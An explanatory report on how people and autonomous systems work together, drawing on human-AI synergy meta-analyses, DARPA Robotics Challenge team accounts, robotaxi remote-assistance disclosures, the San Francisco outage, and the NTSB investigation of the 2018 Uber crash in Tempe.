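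This selection is still useful if nobody knows beforehand who should follow the AI. But a manager who knew Ana's and Ben's scores could get the same result by letting Ana work alone and giving Ben's work to the AI. The researchers can't observe the same person with and without help under identical conditions, so they calculate a lower limit on the share of people who truly gain. Most experiments in the two meta-analyses compare averages, so they can't separate selection from a real improvement in what a person can do.

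### What short laboratory tasks cannot show

Laboratory sessions are too short for rare failures to occur naturally. If a machine fails once in 1,000 runs, a participant who completes 30 trials has only about a 3 percent chance of seeing a failure. Experimenters therefore make their machines fail more often, which probably keeps participants more alert than people who use the real system. Bailey and Scerbo used a single failure over three sessions, which is closer to ordinary work but gives only one result per person. With 20 participants, a detection rate of 50 percent would have a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

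Short experiments also can't show how people change over months. People may learn a machine's weaknesses and become better partners, or they may lose the skill they need to take over from it. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates do not cover long-term learning, skill retention or organisational performance.

Participants in these experiments often have little at stake and know little about the task. In the 2026 analysis, people recruited through online marketplaces benefited less from AI than other participants did. Professionals may know better when to overrule a machine, though the pilots and dispatchers in the flight-planning study still followed bad advice. Many experiments also let people take as long as they like to accept or reject an answer on a screen. Someone supervising a moving robot may have two seconds to respond and may not be looking at it when those two seconds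 start.

Both meta-analyses also mainly measure average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this can undervalue a person who prevents rare but very serious errors.

The evidence on synergy has almost no bearing on hard limits. The 2024 analysis included only experiments that measured the person and the AI each doing the task alone. This excluded every task that one of them could not do without the other, such as a robot's delivery through a door that only a person can open. The average loss of 0.23 therefore applies to optional support. When a robot cannot complete any deliveries without help, a team that completes half of them is an improvement over the robot alone.

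## Case reports from the DARPA robotics competitions

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition held between 2013 and 2015, disaster-response robots and remote operators worked together on long physical tasks. A robot that drops a hose during such a task has to continue from wherever the hose landed, whereas a participant who makes a mistake in most laboratory experiments starts afresh on the next trial. Several teams later published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

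The competition had three stages. In June 2013, teams controlled a simulated version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, in the Virtual Robotics Challenge. They brought real robots, including Atlas, to the Trials that December and the Finals in June 2015. These robots are too old to be a good guide to humanoid robots in 2026. The reliability of current humanoids is hard to state because the industry has no agreed way to measure it, and NIST has only proposed a basic set of tests.

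### Picking up a simulated hose

Some of the researchers who developed Coactive Design were on the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) team that won the virtual contest. Their main example is a task in which the robot had to pick up a hose from a table, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. Each of the 26 teams had five runs at this task, five at walking over mud, hills and debris, and five at driving a car. A run lasted up to 30 minutes and was worth four points. DARPA moved and recoloured objects between runs and imposed a network delay of at least half a second.

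Johnson and colleagues rated each part of picking up the hose in an interdependence analysis table. The robot had two hard limits, since it could not recognise the hose or check whether it had grasped it. An operator could do both with a suitable display. The robot and the operator could each position the hand, but neither was fully reliable at it, so the team let both do it and gave each a way to help the other.

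Because the robot's hand hid the hose from its camera, the team built a three-dimensional model of the scene from sensor data, which operators could view from any angle. Operators changed this view 34 times in an average hose run. They also placed a virtual hose in the model to show the robot where the real one was. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid out of line with the sensor data, so an operator could see the error and drag the virtual hose back into line. Operators made 34 of these corrections during the hose runs. A virtual arm turned green if the real arm could reach a position and red if it couldn't.

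### Three versions of a grasping script

The team first tried to automate grasping and lifting by recording the commands from a successful attempt and playing them back. This failed repeatedly because the robot did not always put its hand in the right place and could not detect whether it was holding the hose. An operator could have checked the grasp, but the script did not pause for her to do so.

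In the second version, the script played one step at a time and showed each movement before the robot made it. The operator could now see what the robot had done and predict what it would do next, but she couldn't change the planned movement. If the hand was about to miss, she had to abandon the script and record a new one.

The third version let her alter, repeat or skip a step. IHMC's final report, *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC) Using Human-Machine Teamwork to Perform Disaster Response* (2017), explains that each scripted command appeared on her screen as if she had just created it. The scripts also defined movements relative to the virtual hose rather than to the robot or the room, so if she moved the virtual hose two centimetres to the left, the scripted movements shifted with it.

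Johnson and colleagues mention "many frustrating failures" of the first version, but they don't count them or give a success rate for the second. They explain why the team made each change but don't measure how much each one helped.

### What recovery was worth

The team did record how the final version performed over its five hose runs in the competition:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Scripts used | 50, or 10 per run |
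| Scripts that ran without intervention | Half |
| Pauses to check the robot's work | 9 per run |
| Operator corrections | 7 per run |
| Scripts that failed | 8 of 50 |
| Failures from which the team recovered | 8 of 8 |

The scripts succeeded 84 percent of the time, even with the operators' corrections. If a task needed ten such scripts, with independent failures and no way to recover from them, all ten would succeed only about 17 percent of the time (0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17). At that rate, the team could have expected to complete fewer than one of its five runs. Instead, it earned 19 of the 20 points for the hose task, because operators could retry a failed step, adjust it or use a different method.

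These figures are rough because there were only 50 scripts. The true success rate could lie anywhere between about 71 and 93 percent, so the chance of ten successes in a row could be as low as 3 percent or nearly as high as 50. The team recovered from eight failures out of eight, which is only enough evidence to claim that it recovers from more than about 69 percent of failures. But even a 69 percent recovery rate would raise the success rate per script from 84 to 95 percent, and the chance of completing all ten from 17 to about 60 percent.

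Some of the recoveries depended on operators moving single arm joints directly, which they did for only 1 percent of their arm commands. They gave the other 99 percent through the virtual arm. Johnson and colleagues judge that the team would have failed three of the five runs without this joint-level control. A designer trying to simplify the screen might well have removed it because it was so rarely used.

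### Twelve falls and 52 points

IHMC scored 52 of 60 points across the three tasks, although its robot fell 12 times. It earned all 20 points for walking, despite a fall on a hill in one run. The team had prepared scripts for rolling over, crawling and standing up, so a fall did not have to end a run.

IHMC gives two conflicting accounts of the hose run that lost a point. In its list of results, the robot fell, ended up under the table, got back up and finished. According to the accompanying text, the robot stayed stuck under the table until time ran out. Either way, being able to recover from every failed script did not guarantee the team full points.

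Driving was the weakest task, with 13 points. In the first two runs, the team lost most of its time to problems getting the robot into the car and ready to drive. During a later turn, the car left the road and had to back away from a building. The automatic method for engaging reverse failed because a bump had shifted the robot in its seat. The operator saw what had happened and engaged reverse another way.

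The team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39 points and fell 12 times, as IHMC did. The other seven teams in the published results fell between 16 and 29 times and scored from 23 to 34 points. Falling less often may have helped the top two teams, but it can't explain the 13-point gap between them. IHMC's ability to recover might explain the gap, as Johnson and colleagues suggest.

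Training is another possible explanation. Anyone on IHMC's team could try out as an operator, but candidates had to earn full marks consistently and repeat the test whenever the software changed. They practised with a heavier hose connector, a lower table and the valve on the other side. IHMC also began with substantial walking software of its own. No team tried a different interface with the same robot software and operators, so it isn't possible to separate the effect of the design method from these advantages, and the people assessing the method had also invented it.

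### From simulation to a real robot

At the Trials, IHMC learned how much its operators' help had depended on clean data. The simulated laser scanner gave sharp outlines, but the real one produced false points behind the edges of objects. The real arm's joint sensors were slightly off, so the operator's screen showed the arm in the wrong position. An operator who relies on such a display can introduce an error while trying to correct one. The team calibrated the arm and added colours that helped operators judge depth.

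The robot's fingers were another weak point because their tendons kept breaking. For several tasks, IHMC replaced one or both hands with simple hooks, exchanging an unreliable ability for a hard limit that the team could plan around. A hook has no tendons to break, but it can't grip a drill. The team used two hooks for opening doors, where the robot needed no grip.

IHMC finished second in the Trials. The team had attached a real hose only once in its laboratory and failed many times, so it expected two points for the hose task, but it scored all four. One success can therefore reveal little about a robot's reliability. The team also knew that the robot's right knee was liable to give way when bent, but in the valve-turning task the operators forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked, and it fell.

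### Small changes in the Finals

At the Finals, each of the 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving, getting out of the car, opening a door, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Teams could make one attempt a day for two days. Only three teams completed all eight tasks within the hour, and several completed none, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA challenge lessons feed new projects*.

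For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams to explain their failures. Many behaviours that had worked during practice were brittle in the competition. KAIST, the South Korean team that won, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. A robot from the Japanese team AIST-NEDO misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rough terrain. Another robot, CHIMP, had problems with changes in friction. The joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University (WPI-CMU) had to change settings that had been stable throughout its tests, perhaps because its robot was running on a battery for the first time.

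More practice under the original conditions would not have revealed most of these problems. IHMC, WPI-CMU and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) all tested their software extensively in simulation and on copies of the course, but still had bugs that caused falls or poor performance.

Unreliable parts could also make an otherwise dependable method a poor choice. WPI-CMU and MIT used both of the robot's hands to pick up and rotate the drill. WPI-CMU found this more dependable than using one hand, provided that both forearms worked, which they rarely did. If each forearm works 70 percent of the time, independently of the other, a two-handed method that succeeds in 95 percent of attempts when both work will succeed only about 47 percent of the time overall. A one-handed method that succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, using whichever arm works, will succeed about 73 percent of the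 time. IHMC used one hand and completed the drilling task on both days.

### Operator errors under time pressure

During practice, IHMC succeeded in more than four out of five attempts at each task. If the rate had been exactly 80 percent and the team could not recover from a failure, it would have completed all eight tasks in about 17 percent of runs. On the first day of the competition, it completed seven. Its robot fell twice, and the second fall prevented it from completing the remaining task.

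Atlas first fell while stepping down from a cinder block. Its ankle could not bend far enough for a steep downward step unless the operators changed how it leaned and how high it stood, and they didn't realise that this step needed the change. The second fall, on the stairs, had several causes, including haste, a programming bug and a sway that the team thinks resulted from the first fall. On the second day, IHMC went more slowly, completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and finished second.

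All of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that robots fell because they were moving too fast. They concluded that time pressure caused operators to make mistakes. They saw operators as the source of both the robots' good performance and many of the failures, and recommended better interfaces as the most cost-effective way to improve results.

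This evidence comes from voluntary self-reports, so it depends on what each team noticed and was willing to disclose. Many of the researchers belonged to WPI-CMU, which had chosen to go slowly, and their conclusion supports that choice. A failure attributed to "operator error" can also reflect a design problem. IHMC's operators forgot or overlooked a setting before the fall on the cinder blocks, but an interface that recognised a steep step could have warned them or changed the setting automatically.

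During the Finals, IHMC had a co-pilot watch the main operator to catch such mistakes and read out reminders from a checklist based on errors in practice. IHMC reports that its data on these exchanges showed a co-pilot can prevent many failures, but it gives no figure in its final report. A co-pilot with this checklist could have prevented the valve fall in the Trials, but a checklist is less useful for a mistake that nobody has made before. The fall on the cinder blocks happened even with a co-pilot and two planners in the control room.

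### Stopping a robot before it falls

WPI-CMU was the only team to attempt every task on both days without a fall or a *reset*, in which people physically rescue the robot. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe a warning system that stopped the robot when it was in danger of pushing itself over, so that an operator could work out what to do.

The system estimated the *corrected capture point*, which predicts roughly where the robot's weight is heading. In one horizontal direction, it is

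*x* + *v*√(*z*/*g*) + *d*,

where *x* is the position of the robot's centre of mass above the ground, *v* is its velocity, *z* is its height and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The last term, *d*, allows for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back against the robot's arm, and for errors in the model of its weight. When the point left a safe area between and beneath the feet, the software stopped the arms and held the robot's pose while continuing to control its balance.

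Suppose the centre of mass of a 150-kilogram robot is one metre above the ground and drifting backwards at 10 centimetres a second. This motion puts the capture point about 3 centimetres behind the centre of mass. If the robot is also pressing on a wall that pushes back with 75 newtons, the correction adds about 5 centimetres. The capture point is then about 8 centimetres behind the centre of mass, so the system could raise an alarm while the centre of mass was still in a safe place. The team found that monitoring the centre of mass alone usually gave a warning too late, and monitoring the centre of pressure under the feet gave too many false alarms.

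The warning system prevented two falls in the Finals. In one case, the robot's right forearm broke as it began to cut the wall, wedging the drill in place and pushing the robot backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator moved it back to a safe position. In another incident, the operators themselves noticed that a foot had come down across two cinder blocks, so they stopped the robot and found a way to continue. Operators could help whether they or the software detected the problem, as long as the robot could hold still while they decided what to do.

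WPI-CMU scored 14 of 16 points over the two days. It failed the drilling task both times, once because of a programming mistake and once because of the broken forearm. To be cautious, the robot took about four seconds per step, although it could walk much faster, and it finished its first run only about 30 seconds before the time limit. The warning system was off while the robot climbed out of the car because the team could not find reliable automatic responses for such a complicated movement.

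IHMC used a similar system for arm movements. It beeped when the capture point was about 2 centimetres off, beeped faster as the error grew, and stopped the arms when the error reached 4 centimetres. IHMC told WPI-CMU that operators no longer had to check every movement repeatedly for collisions. IHMC also found that its robot walked faster and fell less often when a fall would not be disastrous, because the operators' attitudes changed. This complicates the argument for going slowly, though neither team ran a controlled comparison.

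The two teams also had different standards for recovery. IHMC continued its first run in the Finals after a reset and still earned seven points. Atkeson and colleagues argue that a robot is useless in a disaster if people have to go in and rescue it. By that standard, a reset is a failure, although a remote correction still counts as a recovery. They acknowledge that no robot in the Finals, including their own, could have coped with a site like the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

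### Autonomy and performance across the teams

Some reports in the Japanese press blamed the poor results of Japan's teams on a lack of autonomy. Atkeson and colleagues found that the teams, especially the leading ones with Atlas robots, used autonomy in surprisingly similar ways. An operator typically marked an object such as a valve in an image. The software then located it more precisely and planned the movement, while the robot kept its own balance. No robot was fully autonomous or fully under remote control. Because the leading teams divided the work so similarly, comparing their scores can't show whether more autonomy would have helped.

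As independent observers, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) watched 20 of the 23 teams in their control rooms and all 23 robots on the course for *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They classified each team's methods of control and compared them with its task attempts, times and critical incidents. Teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's, and when their displays combined data from several sensors and offered different frames of reference. The finding about displays fits IHMC's experience with its movable view of the hose.

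The observers' findings are stronger evidence than the teams' own explanations, because the observers had no robot in the contest and measured every team the same way. But they are correlations among 20 teams that also differed in their robots, budgets and practice. A well-funded team might have had both a better balance of work and a better robot, without one causing the other.

IHMC also tried to base more of its design decisions on data. In *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) describe changes to Coactive Design that helped the team connect its theory of teamwork to its software and to performance measurements. They credit this with directing the team's limited resources to the most critical problems, but acknowledge that the competition schedule left little room for extensive experiments.

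A designer could replace a plain yellow cell in an interdependence analysis table with figures from the 2013 hose runs: "42 of 50 scripts succeeded, with operator corrections; 8 of 8 failures recovered". The designer could then see that the simulated robot still needed an attentive operator and that the recovery controls were worth keeping.

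## Records and investigations of systems in public use

In the DARPA Finals, a team supported one robot for an hour at a time. A robotaxi company has to run thousands of cars day and night with far fewer people per vehicle, so its cars drive themselves and contact a person only when they need help. Robotaxis also have a better public record than most autonomous systems, because US companies must report crashes to the government and because politicians and accident investigators have examined how the human help works.

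### What the vehicle asks and who decides

The industry calls this help *remote assistance*. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it, and his office published their replies. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that a truck may ask for a person's judgement at an unusual road closure (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The person can send information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The truck follows the advice only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

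Robotaxi companies describe similar arrangements. When a Motional car encounters an ambiguous situation, it stops, describes the situation to a remote agent and proposes a plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its cars ask agents for help with tasks ranging from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car stays in control while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before an agent replies.

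Tesla gives its remote staff more authority than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says nobody has used it outside training.

The companies stress that advising a robotaxi is different from driving it. The safety engineer Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks this distracts from the question of whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The distinction matters for design, because a person steering a car needs a much faster connection than one answering a question. But passengers and other road users are exposed to mistakes in either role.

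### How many cars each person serves

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that provided over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent on duty, but each agent serves fewer at once because some cars will be parked or charging. Agents answer only the kinds of request they have qualified for, and the 70 include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services. Waymo treats its actual ratio of agents to vehicles as confidential.

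So few people might be enough on an ordinary day. The figures work out at about 34 rides for each hour an agent is on duty. If an answer takes 20 seconds, an agent can give 180 an hour, or about five per ride. The 20 seconds is an assumption, since Waymo says only that an exchange typically lasts seconds.

Nobody outside the companies can check this calculation against the real number of requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their vehicles get human help. Markey then called for federal oversight of remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

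Markey's office also criticises connection delays. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. The extra tenth of a second could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but it makes little difference when an agent takes several seconds to answer. A shortage of available agents can add minutes to the wait.

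Zoox monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road reduces the agents' workload but also the company's income, so a company needs to decide in advance how long a queue it will tolerate.

### The San Francisco power outage

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and of others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that cars across the city froze mid-ride.

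Waymo published its explanation the following Tuesday. Its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to the congestion. While city officials were asking residents to stay off the streets, Waymo suspended its service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

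In interdependence analysis, this help counts as optional, because the cars could cross dark junctions alone and Waymo had added the confirmation to make them more reliable. But once a car stopped to wait for confirmation, the help became necessary in practice. Fong's robot avoided this by acting on its own estimate when nobody answered in time. That approach is harder to justify for a car at a busy junction, where a wrong decision could injure someone.

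A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose the agents can answer 100 requests a minute. They keep up if 90 arrive each minute, but if 120 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a car joining it waits six minutes. Each waiting car may also block others, which then need help too.

If every one of the 7,000 crossings had prompted a 20-second request, 70 agents could have answered them all in about 33 minutes, so the total number of crossings doesn't explain the backlog. Unless far fewer agents were on duty than in February, the requests must have bunched together, taken longer than usual or needed agents with particular qualifications. Waymo does not say how many requests its cars sent, how long they waited or how many cars got stuck, so no success rate can be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings.

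The confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. A rule that is safe for ten cars can become unworkable for hundreds, even if each car is as reliable as before. Stopping has the same weakness, because dozens of stationary cars at the busiest junctions can obstruct a fire engine, whereas one is only a nuisance.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the update gives cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo also promised to improve its emergency procedures and to keep updating its training for police and firefighters. If cars request confirmation less often, agents will have shorter queues but will also catch fewer mistakes. Whether the change makes the service safer depends on how often agents corrected a bad decision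 when cars requested confirmation, and Waymo hasn't published that figure.

### School buses and wrong answers

US drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children on or off. Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had illegally passed stopped buses. This kind of recall requires the company to correct a fault, which it can do by updating the cars' software.

A fault like this can escape testing and still occur regularly in a large fleet. Suppose, using invented rates, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles and wrongly passes one in 100 of them. Over 50,000 test miles, it would meet about ten buses and have a 90 percent chance of stopping for them all. Tests during the summer holidays would be even less likely to reveal the fault, because fewer school buses are running. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so at the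 same rates it would meet 800 buses and illegally pass eight of them every week. A company could therefore test carefully, find nothing and then receive complaints from a school district within days.

A software error also affects more cars in a larger robotaxi fleet because every car has it, whereas one human driver's misunderstanding of the rule about school buses doesn't cause other drivers to make the same mistake. The company can correct all its cars at once, but a bad correction would also reach them all.

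The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that in one of these illegal passes, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent before passing a bus with its stop sign extended. Markey's office cites this finding to challenge the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

How well a car can reject bad advice depends on what it can detect. Waymo's letter describes a car that detected a cyclist about to enter its path and therefore delayed a manoeuvre that an agent had suggested. But if a car requests help because it cannot tell whether a bus is loading children, it has little basis for checking the agent's answer. In such cases, the agent's help is most valuable and a wrong answer is most dangerous.

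Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but it offers no evidence for either explanation. Its summary also does not show whether the car would have stopped without the agent's advice. The agent may have caused the car to pass the bus, or may have failed to correct a mistake the car was already making. A designer would need to know which happened, because better agents would help in both cases, but having the car ask for help less often would help only in the first.

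### The Tempe crash

Before driverless services began, companies usually tested their cars with an operator behind the wheel who had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with an operator struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor data, its cameras and the operator's phone records.

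The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, but it never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
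| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
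| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |

A hard limit in prediction and unreliable classification combined to produce this sequence. The software had no function for expecting a pedestrian to cross away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted the crossing from her movement if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, but it kept changing her classification and discarded the record of her earlier positions each time. Without that record, it treated her as stationary or as likely to travel along her lane.

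Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they made the software wait one second before responding to an emergency that called for hard braking. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking could have reduced the severity of the impact.

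The operator was supposed to fill this gap, but for about five of the last six seconds she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The alarm came too late to help, because the car travelled less than four metres between it and the impact.

An attentive driver would probably have done better. The NTSB calculated that she would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The agency named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Other contributing factors included the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement, and Arizona's insufficient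 oversight of testing.

### Why the operator did not work as backup

The operator could take control at any moment by steering or braking, so the car had high directability but little observability to match. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement. Nothing alerted her that the software kept changing its classification of an object ahead. She had to notice the hazard herself and work out that the car would not respond.

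She also had little reason to expect trouble. She had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had travelled it about 50,000 times. Earlier laboratory experiments had found that people monitor reliable automation poorly. In the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before the crash, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. Someone who looks away for a third of the time will miss about a third of the one-second emergencies that occur at random moments, even if they react instantly to the rest.

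Uber had removed other forms of backup. About five months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, who had to use the tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the car could not prioritise conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

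After the crash, Uber made changes to rely less on a single operator's vigilance. It restored the second operator and added a camera system that sends an alert inside the car and a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. It also changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. The software now keeps an object's history when its classification changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes to reduce the severity of a crash it cannot avoid.

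Waymo's remote agents respond to requests from its cars and do not watch them continuously, so they do not have to stay alert for a rare emergency. But remote assistance could not have replaced the operator in Tempe, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact and a remote answer takes several seconds. Waymo acknowledges in its letter that requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time. A company that removes the person from the driver's seat therefore needs software that can avoid collisions by itself, and can use remote agents only for problems that leave time for an answer.

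### What intervention counts measure

The number of human interventions, which companies and critics often treat as a measure of how autonomous a vehicle is, depends heavily on what they count. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests for help. The cars resolve 900 before anyone answers, and agents confirm the car's plan in 95 and correct it in five. Three companies with identical cars could report 1,000, 100 and five interventions. Markey asked the companies how often sessions occur and how often they change the vehicle's driving plan, but got neither figure.

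A drop in requests can also be misleading. Waymo wrote in its letter that requests per mile have fallen materially as its software has improved. That may well be true, but a company can produce the same drop by programming its cars to send fewer requests, as Waymo did for dark traffic lights. Request counts also exclude errors the software makes without registering uncertainty. The software in the Tempe crash would have sent no useful request before the final seconds, so a request count would not have revealed the problem any earlier.

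Changes in the mix of requests are even harder to interpret. Motional reports that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. If the cars made 100 requests over a given distance in 2022, about 90 concerned obstacles and ten concerned other problems. If the other requests stayed at ten, obstacle requests fell to less than one, and the cars need far less help overall. If the total stayed at 100, obstacle requests fell to six but other requests rose to 94. Motional attributes this change to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, which fits either case.

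### What crash rates and investigations can show

Crash rates measure results that matter to the public, and large fleets drive enough miles to estimate them well. Waymo claims in its letter that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own comparison, and it depends on how well the human figures match the roads and times of day its cars drive. But 127 million miles is enough to reveal a large difference in fairly common kinds of crash.

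The result applies to the cars together with their remote agents, maintenance staff and restrictions on where they operate. It does not show how safe the cars would be if nobody answered their requests. It also leaves out most of the harm from the San Francisco outage, because a car that blocks a junction without hitting anything does not raise the crash rate.

For rarer events, even this distance is too short. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars have a lower rate. At Waymo's 4 million miles a week, that would take about 75 weeks, during which the company would probably update the software many times. Smaller fleets provide much weaker evidence. Nuro reports 1.7 million autonomous miles with no incidents in which it was at fault, which puts the 95 percent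 upper limit on its rate of such incidents at about one per 570,000 miles.

Counting only crashes for which the company was at fault can hide a problem with the car's behaviour. Over about 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, including 25 rear-end crashes, and the Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two. A car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to a rear-end crash even if the law blames the driver behind, though the NTSB does not say that this happened in these cases. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian, so they gave no direct warning of the Tempe crash.

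Unlike a crash rate, an investigation can explain how a failure happened. By matching the software's classifications to the operator's gaze, the NTSB identified several changes that might have saved the pedestrian. But investigators usually study serious accidents, so their cases don't show how often a weakness causes harm or how often a person prevents it. Other operators may have noticed a hazard and braked in time, leaving no accident to investigate.

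Audits can examine procedures, which crash rates and accident reports do not cover well. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD visited one of Waymo's remote assistance centres and checked its training and practices against an industry standard. Waymo reports in its letter that the programme conformed, but gives no rate of correct answers. To estimate how much the agents contribute, an auditor could take a random sample of requests, establish the right answer to each from the recordings, and compare it with the car's proposal and the agent's advice. The auditor would also need to sample driving without requests, to find mistakes that the car did not recognise.

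Companies that use software agents face similar difficulties in counting interventions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that, by its own measure, over half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it does not show the agents' overall success rate or how many failures people tried to prevent but could not.
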